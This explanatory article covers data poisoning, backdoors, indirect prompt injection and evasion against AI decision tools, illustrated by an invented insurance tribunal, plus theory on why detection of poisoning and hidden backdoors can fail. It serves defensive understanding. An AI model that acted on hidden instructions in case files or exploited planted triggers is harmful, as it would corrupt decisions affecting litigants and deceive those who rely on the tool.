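# Data integrity attacks on AI decision systems

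## What an AI decision system takes in, and where it can be corrupted

An AI decision system is software with a learned model that makes, recommends or prepares a decision about a person, a claim or an event. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, and arbitral institutions have begun to use them to draft awards. The model learns its decision rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, and the software applies those rules to the documents and figures in each case. Someone who corrupts either the examples or the case materials can therefore change the decision without altering the program.

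*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Language models now read invoices, surveys and witness statements, and the people who write those documents often stand to gain or lose money depending on the model's answer.

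### A tribunal and a damaged roof

In this invented example, a tribunal hears storm-damage claims. A householder says that a gale stripped the slates from her roof and asks for £18,000. Her insurer replies that the slates were already failing and that £4,000 covers the wind damage. The tribunal passes the dispute to an AI tool trained on several thousand of the tribunal's past decisions. The tool looks up current prices for slate and labour. This step is called retrieval, which means finding outside documents at the time of a decision and adding them to what the model reads. The tool also reads the case file, which is the set of documents, data and statements it receives for this decision. It then drafts a finding, which a human adjudicator can adopt or change. The householder and the insurer are both interested parties, because each supplies data to the system and benefits from a particular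 decision.

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) already offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. They trained it on past awards, more than 1,500 according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and refined it with examples labelled by experts. A human arbitrator reviews and authorises each outcome. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reported that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. There is therefore little evidence about how such tools behave under pressure from real litigants, and most of the evidence below comes from related systems.

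### Four entry points

Corrupt data can reach the tribunal's tool in four places.

| Entry point | In the storm-damage tribunal | Who can reach it | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past decisions and the files behind them; the general-purpose model underneath | The builder, its suppliers and labelling staff; indirectly, parties who appear often | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
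| Retrieved material and stored memory | The price database; notes that the tool keeps from earlier cases | Anyone who can edit the database or its sources; for memory, parties to earlier cases | Until someone corrects the entry or deletes the note |
| Case file | Claim form, photographs, surveys, invoices, written argument | Both parties and their experts | One case, unless the content passes into memory or training |
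| Feedback on past decisions | Appeals, adjudicators' corrections, complaints | Parties who appeal or complain; reviewing staff | From the next retraining until someone removes the feedback and retrains again |

Damage to training data is the hardest to undo. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes it as persistent and introduced through the supply chain, whereas injected commands are transient and come from a third party. A tribunal that buys a general-purpose model and trains it further on its own clean archive cannot assume that this will remove earlier corruption. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which malicious behaviour planted in a model survived both later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and safety training. Outsiders can also corrupt training data, because general models learn from web pages. Some dataset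 publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and replace its content.

The insurer, unlike the householder, can also attack through the tool's training data. It appears before the tribunal hundreds of times, and the tool learned from an archive that includes its submissions. The insurer controls what those submissions say, but the tribunal decides the outcomes, which serve as their labels. NIST's taxonomy uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. This is a realistic position for an attacker but a weaker one, because clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

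When a system relies on retrieval, one bad entry can affect many decisions. If someone changes the price of slate in the database, every award that relies on that price changes too. Vassilev and colleagues describe work in which a single crafted document, added to the collection that a system searches, could serve several of an attacker's aims. Stored memory carries a related risk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists contamination of memory across users among the weak points of deployed systems. In the tribunal, the tool might save a note about a surveyor's reliability from one dispute and apply it in another.

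Feedback is easy to overlook as a point of attack because it looks like quality control. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count altered feedback as a form of poisoning, and the NIST taxonomy describes one such case. Industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining trains the detector to accept them, so a real attack later goes unnoticed. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a faster case, in which users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay redirected its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it. At the tribunal, feedback could be skewed without anyone forging data. If an insurer appeals every loss and householders seldom appeal, the uncontested decisions will lean towards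 the insurer. If the builder treats those decisions as correct, the next version of the tool will lean the same way.

Data that enters the system at one point can also reach the others. Case files from one year become training data the next, and when the tool summarises a document into memory, the summary remains after the case for which a party filed the document has ended.

### Integrity, accuracy, completeness and bias

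Data have integrity when nobody has altered or inserted them without authorization. This depends on their history, not on whether they are true. If the householder's roofer lays twenty-five square metres of slate but issues an invoice for forty, the invoice is false, but it has integrity as long as nobody tampers with it afterwards. A clerk with no authority to edit the surveyor's report might change the date of the storm from the 12th to the 21st, which happens to be correct, and the report would lose its integrity even though it had become more accurate.

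Authentic data can still be incomplete. The insurer's surveyor took nine photographs, and the insurer files only the four that show moss and old repairs. Data can also be biased. If the tribunal has for years awarded too little on older houses, its archive accurately records those awards, and a tool that learns from it will repeat the bias. Provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed them, addresses integrity. It would show that the invoice came from the roofer, but not how much slate he laid.

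Security researchers use "integrity" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Because this definition depends on the system's output, the roofer's invoice could cause an integrity violation even if every document in the file stayed intact. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also treat the correctness of the model's behaviour as part of integrity. A tribunal buying "integrity protection" should ask whether the seller means intact documents or correct model behaviour.

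### The attacks and their aims

Data poisoning means inserting or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The NIST taxonomy limits the term to the training stage, while Hershkovitz extends it to "upstream knowledge repositories", which include material that a system only looks up. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object that "poisoning" alone is too vague, since it could refer to training data, a search collection or a memory. The narrow sense is more useful in disputes because the repairs differ. Deleting a false price from material the system looks up takes a minute, while a poisoned model needs retraining.

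A poisoner may only want to make the tool worse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls this an availability attack, since it takes away a service that others rely on. In an early example from 2008, spam emails filled with words from legitimate mail caused a filter trained on them to block legitimate mail. In the tribunal, the motive would be to discredit the tool or delay payment. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning, which would suit a party that wants one particular decision, is harder to detect because it changes the output for a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. Researchers have also shown an attack that falls between these two, poisoning models against a whole subpopulation. An insurer could benefit from using this against, for example, every slate roof in one district.

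A third aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and relabelled those images as the class they wanted. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning, conditional on the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Controlling the later input is inconvenient for most attackers, but a litigant can do it by filing a document.

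The remaining attacks do not change the model. A hidden instruction is text placed in a document to command the AI that reads it, usually in a form that people cannot see. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which commands reach a model through outside content rather than from its user. It works because a language model receives data and instructions as one run of text, with no reliable marker to distinguish the surveyor's findings from an order to reject the claim. Stripping out anything that resembles an instruction is an awkward remedy in a tribunal, because legitimate pleadings are full of requests ("the claimant asks the tribunal to award…"). *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the general point that whether an injected text is dangerous depends on the user's authorised task and the surrounding system as well as on the words.

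Misleading evidence is false, selective or slanted content that works by being believed, as the invoice and the four photographs do. It contains no command to the AI. Even honest advocacy may sway a model, and researchers can measure by how much. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave each model the facts of a case, the legal issue and two opposing arguments in random order, and told it to decide as a court in the relevant jurisdiction would. Every model received the same prompts so that any differences in the verdicts would come from the models.

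Evasion means altering an input so that the system misclassifies it. In the textbook case, a photograph is changed too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier mistakes wear for wind damage. Evasion differs from misleading evidence because the altered photograph would not change a human surveyor's opinion, whereas a false invoice might.

For any of these attacks, the number that matters to a litigant is the verdict change rate, the share of cases in which manipulation changes the decision the system would otherwise have given. It can be far lower than the rate at which a model appears to follow the attacker's instruction. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five models on human-rights cases, adding a fake registry note to the facts that directed the model to find a violation. One model found a violation in 96.4% of cases, but the note changed its verdict in only 18.5%, because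 it would have found a violation in most cases anyway.

### Where the NIST taxonomy fits disputes badly

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It is the nearest thing the field has to a common vocabulary, and it serves a tribunal well for attacks on training data but less well for attacks through the case file. The taxonomy describes indirect prompt injection as the work of a third party, often at the expense of the system's primary user, and lists control over the documents a model will read as a capability that some attackers have. In a dispute, procedural rules give both sides that capability. The insurer is entitled to put documents in the file but not to use them to give instructions to the tribunal's software, and a technical check that the file is unchanged since it arrived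 would not detect an instruction already hidden in it.

Some of the categories are also odd. The taxonomy classes the corruption of a retrieval collection as indirect prompt injection, although a false slate price contains no instruction. It classes as evasion the experience of ID.me, an identity-checking service that several US states used for unemployment benefits. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some of those people wore masks or used deepfakes, but others showed pictures of somebody else, which is simply false evidence that a tired clerk might also accept.

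The scheme has no clear category for omission. Under the NIST definition of evasion, the attacker modifies an input, but an insurer that withholds five photographs has modified nothing. By design, the scheme excludes errors that arise without an adversary, which is reasonable for a security taxonomy. But the householder loses the same money whether a rival supplier falsified the price of slate or a typist misplaced a decimal point, and the tribunal has to correct both.

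### What each kind of evidence can answer

Mathematical theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether any test could tell a tampered file from a clean one, or when a party gains by misleading the tool. Checking whether a real tribunal meets those assumptions requires other methods.

Controlled experiments show whether a given manipulation changes a given model's output, and how often. One experiment planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents. The usual weakness of such experiments is their assumptions about the attacker. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most published attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a model's error changes with small changes to the input, but that real attackers may not. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector supports this. Among 4,600 samples that the detector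 had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the threat from sophisticated attacks and miss crude ones.

Measurements of deployed systems can show how they respond, or how much manipulated material is in circulation, but outsiders can seldom see why a system answered as it did. Reported cases, such as the court filings in Connecticut and Brazil, show that a problem occurs outside the laboratory. They cannot show how often it occurs, because manipulation that succeeds without attracting attention is the least likely to be reported.

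## Theory of why decisions follow the data

The builder of the tribunal's tool supplies past claims, each labelled with its outcome. A training program then searches a set of possible rules for the one whose decisions differ from the fewest labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this empirical risk minimisation. Risk is the share of cases that a rule decides wrongly. The program can measure it only on the training examples, and the builder hopes that a rule with few errors there will also make few on new claims.

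The examples therefore determine which rule the tool uses, and if someone changes enough labels, a different rule will fit them best. The builder keeps some control by choosing which rules the program may consider and how heavily it counts each kind of error. Language models learn similarly, using the next word of a text as the label. Their training only approximates the best fit, because the search covers billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

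### Quantity, and where the examples come from

A rule's error rate on the examples estimates its error rate on all claims, but chance makes the estimate somewhat wrong. This sampling error is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Diochnos uses, limits how often the estimate can be wrong by more than a given amount. With 1,000 independent examples, the estimated error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time. With 4,000, it is within 2.1 points.

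The program compares many rules at once, so a bad rule might score well by luck. The number of examples needed to guard against this grows only logarithmically with the number of rules, so comparing a million rules takes less than five times as many examples as checking one.

All this assumes that the examples are random draws from the claims the tool will later decide, and an archive of disputes is nothing of the kind. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018 what the departure costs. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives his formula for the error of a sample average:

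error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the spread of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and whether a case enters the sample. Suppose a region has 100,000 storm claims, 20,000 of them reach the tribunal, and the correlation between reaching the tribunal and the size of the loss is 0.05. The average loss in the archive is then wrong by a tenth of σ, which is the typical error of a random sample of 100 claims. An insurer that settles its worst cases before the hearing could produce such a correlation without filing any false documents.

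Meng called this the "Big Data Paradox", and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes his summary: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A poll before the 2024 US presidential election shows the effect. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compared each state's error with the error expected from random sampling. The estimates of Donald Trump's vote stayed within the usual two standard deviations in small samples such as Wyoming's, but missed by more than ten in the largest, such as those of California and Texas.

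### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers measure the value of data for language models by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The best-known curve, the Chinchilla law of 2022, was fitted to more than 400 models. It has one term that shrinks as the model grows, another that shrinks as the data grow, and a constant floor. The data term falls as D^−0.28, where D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Halving this term takes about twelve times as much text, compared with four times as many examples to halve a sampling error.

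Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to the law:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

L is the loss, N now stands for the number of parameters, Q is the share of uncorrupted samples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The researchers trained small models on two tasks, English-to-German translation and next-word prediction, with 63 runs for each. They corrupted between none and half of the samples, blanking out half the tokens in each corrupted sample for translation and replacing half with random ones for prediction. The fitted γ was about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for prediction. Since theory suggests a value of 1 or more, they concluded that models withstand moderate corruption better than theory predicts.

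The fitted γ should be divided by the fitted β before that comparison with 1, because in the theory the exponent describes how corruption shrinks the effective number of examples, and the loss depends on that number raised to the power β. The result is about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for prediction. On this reading, a corrupted document was worth almost nothing to the prediction models, even though half of it was intact, and the loss was about the same as if the document had been deleted. Corrupted translation pairs kept roughly a quarter of their value.

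A builder short of data can show the program the same examples several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports an earlier finding that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, and that the gains stop at around 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that repetition does harm beyond a threshold that depends on the amount of data. This matters for specialised tools because an archive of 1,500 awards is tiny. Repetition also shows the program a false award as many extra times as a genuine one.

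Cleaning the data does not always help either. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), "no filter can be the best filter" for language models. To explain this, the paper cites theoretical work in which a model flexible enough to learn how the noise arises can do better with the noisy data, while a less capable model gains from cleaning. These results concern average performance, so a filter that does not improve the average could still be useful if it removes ten false awards about one kind of roof.

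### Random label errors

Suppose a tired clerk records the wrong outcome in a share e of past claims, at random. A rule that is truly wrong in a share r of cases will disagree with the clerk's labels in two situations: the label is right and the rule is wrong, or the label is wrong and the rule is right. Adding the two gives

(1 − e) × r + e × (1 − r) = e + r × (1 − 2e)

Suppose one rule is wrong in 5% of cases, another is wrong in 15%, and the clerk mislabels 20%. The rules then disagree with the labels in 23% and 29% of cases. The better rule still scores better, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six, a factor of (1 − 2e), where e is the clerk's error rate.

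Detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many examples, because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples. So 10,000 labels with 20% flipped are about as informative as 10,000 × 0.36 = 3,600 clean ones. With 40% flipped, they are as informative as 400 clean labels, and with 50% flipped they carry no information because they are random. Below 50%, a builder can recover the lost accuracy by adding more examples.

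Diochnos also shows how a builder can estimate e. If some rule in the set is perfect, it disagrees with the labels at rate e, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate among the rules approximates e. A tribunal could seldom rely on this estimate, because when the best rule disagrees with a fifth of past awards, the labels may be wrong or the cases may depend on facts missing from the tool's data.

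Diochnos sets out a theorem by Robert Sloan which shows that whether a malicious clerk does more damage than a tired one depends on what the clerk can choose. Suppose chance selects the claims whose labels the clerk may change, and the clerk, knowing all the earlier records, decides which of those labels to flip. The number of examples that suffices against a tired clerk's random flips also suffices here. The malicious clerk usually leaves fewer wrong labels, because he can decline to flip.

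### Errors that someone chooses

Flipping labels does more damage when the attacker chooses which ones to flip. A simple tool might count the warning signs on a roof, such as moss or slipped slates, and assign one decision to each count. The attacker selects a few counts that together cover 4% of claims and flips just over half of the labels at each. The best-fitting rule follows the majority at every count, so it decides that whole 4% wrongly, even though the attacker changed little more than 2% of the labels. Diochnos proves this for counting rules like this one, given a large enough sample. The same number of random flips would have made 10,000 labels about as useful as 9,200 clean ones, a loss hardly anyone would have noticed.

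Where the tool predicts amounts of money, an attacker can also choose how large a lie to tell. If 99 honest claims are for £1,000 each and one false claim is for £101,000, the false claim doubles the mean to £2,000. The median, the middle value when the claims are put in order, is still £1,000. The builder chooses between the mean and the median, perhaps without noticing, when deciding how the program should count errors. The mean is the single figure that minimises the total of the squared errors, and the median minimises the total of their absolute sizes.

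Statisticians express the difference through the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push an estimate beyond any limit. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to Hodges in 1967 and gives the breakdown point for a sample of n records as 1/n for the mean and about a half for the median. In a sample of 100 claims, that means replacing one claim to break the mean and about 50 to break the median. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a half is the best possible for estimators that shift by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally. An estimator that ignores the data, such as a tool that awards every claimant £1,000, is perfectly robust, with a breakdown point of 1, but useless for deciding claims.

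A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited damage. If 20 of 100 claims are inflated, about 62% of the 80 honest claims fall below the median of all 100, rather than half. An insurer or a builders' federation might be content with a shift of that size.

To study such limited damage, theorists use Peter Huber's contamination model. Each record comes from an honest source P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a source Q that may be anything at all, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), when ε is below a fifth the squared error of the median is at most of the order

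σ² × (1/n + ε²)

and no method achieves a better rate. Collecting more records shrinks 1/n and leaves ε² where it was. With 1% contamination the two terms are equal at 10,000 records. At a million records the contamination term is a hundred times the other, and further collecting at the same level of contamination is close to pointless.

### Tracing a decision to its examples

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) applies the same mixture to trained models. When the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, but raises the loss on clean data in proportion to ε². This is because training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is nearly zero and a small change in the parameters has little effect. The slope is generally not zero for the model's answer in a particular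 case, so that answer moves in proportion to ε. A tool's overall accuracy can therefore look normal while some of its decisions have shifted noticeably.

The square law is an idealisation. In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and length of training. They attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. They measured general quality under random corruption, so their curves cannot predict the success of a targeted attack.

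The formula for the parameter shift, −ε H⁻¹ g, explains much about which decisions are vulnerable. The vector g is the difference between the loss gradients on the poisoned and clean data. H is the curvature of the training loss, which is high in directions that many examples constrain. Where few examples bear on a question, the curvature is low, H⁻¹ is large, and the same g moves the parameters further.

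An influence function applies this calculation to a single training example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as an estimate of how giving one example slightly more weight would change the parameters and hence a prediction. With this method, which goes back to Frank Hampel in 1974, the builder does not have to retrain the model without each example in turn. A record's influence on the mean grows without limit as its distance from the mean increases, but its influence on the median is bounded, because a claim of £101,000 affects the median no more than one of £1,001.

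A householder who lost could in principle use influence functions to estimate which past awards had counted against her, but for language models the estimates would be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the training examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that an example may score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the query. An award might top the list because the same surveyor wrote the report, for instance. An investigator could use the list to decide where to look first, but it would be weak evidence that a particular award caused the decision.

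### Whether more data dilutes bad data

For some purposes, a few bad records have little effect in a large enough archive. If an attacker can insert only k records, then ε is k/n, and the contamination term ε² shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error as honest records accumulate. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows how to calculate the number of bad records that the best method can tolerate without losing its usual rate of accuracy. For a single average, that number is roughly the square root of n, so 100 in an archive of 10,000 and 1,000 in an archive of a million.

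The argument depends on the attacker's contribution staying fixed while the archive grows. If an insurer files a slanted survey in every twentieth case, its slanted surveys will still make up 5% of the archive when the archive is ten times as large.

The argument also fails for rare cases. Suppose the archive holds 20 honest awards about slates that frost loosened before a gale, and an interested party adds 10 false ones against the householder. A third of the awards on that question are now false, whether the rest of the archive holds 3,000 awards about other damage or 3 million. If all 20 honest awards favoured the householder, she still has a majority of 20 to 10. But honest tribunals disagree, and if only 14 of the 20 favoured her, the false awards leave her in the minority, 14 to 16.

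Dilution gives some protection when the rare cases follow the common pattern, because a model does not learn each kind of damage separately. What it has learned about slates and gales in general may then outweigh a few strange awards on frost. Dilution cannot help when the rare cases are exceptions to the pattern, because the common cases then carry no information about them.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a stark version of this point, which Diochnos restates. Suppose that 95% of claims are ordinary and 5% are of one rare kind, and that two candidate rules agree on the ordinary claims and disagree on the rare ones. An attacker replaces about one example in 21 with a rare claim that has the wrong label. Out of 21,000 examples, the program then receives on average 19,000 ordinary claims, 1,000 rare ones with the right label and 1,000 with the wrong label. It would receive the same mixture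 if the other rule were true, so no learning method can determine which rule is correct, however many examples it receives. In general, the attack succeeds once the attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, where ε is now the share of rare claims. The rarer the kind of claim, the smaller the share of examples the attacker needs to control.

More genuine data of the rare kind does help. With 200 genuine frost awards, 10 false ones are under 5% of the total. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the archive can also limit the effect of a fixed number of bad records. For backdoors, the number of bad documents may matter more than their share, even in very large collections, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found by experiment.

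### When the decision rests on one document

Even a perfectly trained tool depends on the evidence the parties file, which may be a single item. Suppose the householder files a dated photograph that shows her slates intact on the day before the gale. Suppose also that everyone with a true claim has such a photograph, and that 1% of people with false claims have one by honest accident, perhaps because the camera's clock was wrong. The photograph is then 100 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the photograph equal the odds beforehand times this ratio, so even odds become 100 to 1.

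Now let 5% of false claims come with a forged photograph. A false claim can acquire a photograph by accident, with probability 0.01, or failing that by forgery, with probability 0.99 × 0.05. The likelihood ratio becomes

1 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 1 / 0.0595 ≈ 17

Better photography cannot restore it. Even if clocks were never wrong, removing the 0.01 would raise the ratio only to 1/0.05 = 20.

| Likelihood ratio if nobody forges | If 1% of false claims come with a forgery | If 5% do |
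|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 |

The effect of forgery on a decision depends on how common true claims are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and each true claim comes with a genuine photograph. The 900 false claims come with 9 accidental photographs and about 45 forgeries, or one for 5% of false claims. If a tribunal accepts every claim with a photograph, about 65% of the claims it accepts will be true, compared with 92% if nobody forged. Anyone who confuses the 5% of false claims that come with a forgery with the share of photographs that are forged, about 29%, will misjudge the evidence.

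Courts have faced this problem with DNA evidence. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* reports the argument that a tiny probability of a chance match is irrelevant, or unfairly prejudicial, when tampering or laboratory error is far more likely. An expert may testify that the chance of a coincidental match is one in 90 billion, but if laboratories wrongly report a match once in a thousand comparisons, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000.

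Extra documents raise the cap only if they could not all be false for the same reason. Two photographs from unconnected people, each with a ratio of 17, together give a ratio of more than 280. But if both come from the householder, and anyone willing to forge one would forge the other, a false claim still has about a 5% chance of coming with both photographs, so the second raises the ratio only from 17 to 20. An AI tool that counts supporting documents without checking who supplied them will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence in a large file.

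A trained tool may apply the wrong ratio, because it learns from the archive how much weight to give a photograph. If the tribunal failed to detect past forgeries, the archive records the claims they supported as valid, and the tool learns that such photographs almost always accompany true claims.

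## Theory of when tampering can be detected

A tribunal that suspects tampering can ask whether the data have changed since they were recorded, whether they look unusual compared with similar data, and whether they are true. A check that helps with one of these questions may be useless for the others, as three documents from storm-damage claims illustrate.

| Document | Changed since recording? | Unusual? | True? |
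|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer's inflated invoice | No | No | No |
| Survey that a clerk corrected without authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest claim for a roof of rare hand-cut slates | No | Yes | Yes |

Only evidence from outside a document can show whether it is true. The tribunal could measure the roof, or ask the slate merchant how much the roofer bought. Gathering such evidence takes time for every document, so builders of AI tools rely on checks for signs of alteration or unusual content, which software can run on millions of records.

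### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the tribunal records a survey's hash on the day of filing and computes it again before the tool reads the file, a mismatch shows that the file has changed. The tribunal must keep the recorded hash away from anyone who might alter the file, since that person could otherwise replace both.

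A digital signature also ties the file to a signer. The surveyor holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the survey to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly sign a new document, even after seeing many signed ones. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the surveyor's key signed exactly this text, but not that the surveyor inspected the roof.

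Hashes and signatures can reveal only changes made to a file after they are computed. If a developer hashes web pages when downloading them, the hashes won't reveal anything an attacker had already inserted. Harmless changes also cause mismatches, such as when a clerk's software compresses a photograph while saving it.

### How well any statistical test can do

A test for unusual data can raise a false alarm on clean data or miss tampered data. The total variation distance (TV) between the clean and tampered data distributions limits how low a test can keep both error rates. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

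Suppose that 20% of honest invoices are for large roofs, 30% for medium ones and 50% for small ones, while the shares among inflated invoices are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is 0.2. A test that flags every large roof raises a false alarm on 20% of honest invoices and misses 60% of inflated ones, so its error rates add up to 80%. No other test based on roof size has a lower total. If a test flags a share P of clean data and a share Q of tampered data, then

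false alarms + misses = P + (1 − Q) = 1 − (Q − P) ≥ 1 − TV

because Q − P cannot exceed the distance. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply this bound to backdoors. It holds however much computing power the tester has, and even if the tester knows both distributions exactly. If a fraudster inflates invoices so that they match the honest ones in every recorded respect, the distance is zero and the error rates add up to at least 100%. Flagging 1% of invoices at random does as well as any test, and catches 1% of the false ones.

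The distance between a clean archive and a poisoned one is at most the expected number of poisoned records times the distance between a single clean record and a single poisoned one. If the single-record distance is 0.02 and the attacker adds ten records, the archive-level distance is at most 0.2, so any test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 80%. With fifty poisoned records, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out a perfect test. An attack that needs only a few records therefore takes less work and is harder to detect.

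Poisoning training data works only if it changes the data's distribution, so an effective attack has to leave a statistical trace. If the poisoned archive had the same distribution as a clean one, labels included, training would produce the same models with the same probabilities. Suppose training on the poisoned archive produces a backdoor 90% of the time and training on a clean one never does. Someone who knew the trigger could detect the poisoning by training a model and testing the trigger on it, and would miss it only in the 10% of cases where no backdoor formed. Defenders have difficulty because they don't know the trigger. A false invoice in a case file, by contrast, has to change only one decision and can do so while looking exactly like an honest invoice.

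Pichler and colleagues also prove limits on detection when the defender does not know the attack. They consider a detector that has exact knowledge of the clean distribution but knows only that the distribution of poisoned records is very different from it. If the number of possible records is infinite, then for every such detector there is an attack against which it does no better than chance. If the number is finite, a large enough archive would help, but it would have to be impractically large. For an average error of 10% and a distance of at least 0.999 between the clean and poisoned distributions, detection would require at least 10^3697 training records for a collection of small colour photographs and about a billion for a table of census data.

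For example, suppose clean records are spread evenly over an enormous number of possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. The distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999, and anyone who knew the secret thousandth would recognise the poison almost at once. Without that knowledge, an observer sees a scatter of different records in both cases and gets a clue only when the attacker's records begin to repeat.

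The theorem covers detectors that must work against every attack. Detectors that assume something about the attacker, such as that the trigger is always a small patch, can work while the assumption holds, but it may not hold for long once an attacker knows the test. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues took a test that reduces each record to one number and checks whether the numbers follow the expected bell curve. They replaced one in two clean records with a shifted copy that carried the opposite label, choosing the shift so that the distribution of that number stayed the same. The classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test did not detect the tampering on 150 records.

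### Alarms in a large archive

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose an archive of a million records contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it flags 247.5 of the poisoned records and 9,997.5 of the 999,750 clean ones, for a total of 10,245. Only about 2.4% of the flagged records are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.025%.

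Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the builder does with an alarm. Deleting every flagged record removes 1% of the clean data and leaves two or three poisoned records, which is worthwhile if the clean records are largely interchangeable. But a detector that looks for unusual records will flag rare honest ones more often than common ones, so deleting what it flags might remove most of the tribunal's few awards about frost. An alarm that is wrong 97.6% of the time is worthless as grounds for accusing a party of tampering.

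A second test with the same error rates, run only on the flagged records, would leave about 345 alarms, of which 71% would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. Often they will not, because an honest but unusual claim, such as one for hand-cut slates, can trigger both. Builders can rarely do this arithmetic for a real detector. Almost all the defences that Pichler and colleagues examined had been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false alarm rate for clean ones.

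### Backdoors planted by the trainer

So far the attacker has supplied data to an honest builder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest builder. A bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the backdoor because such altered applications almost never turn up by chance.

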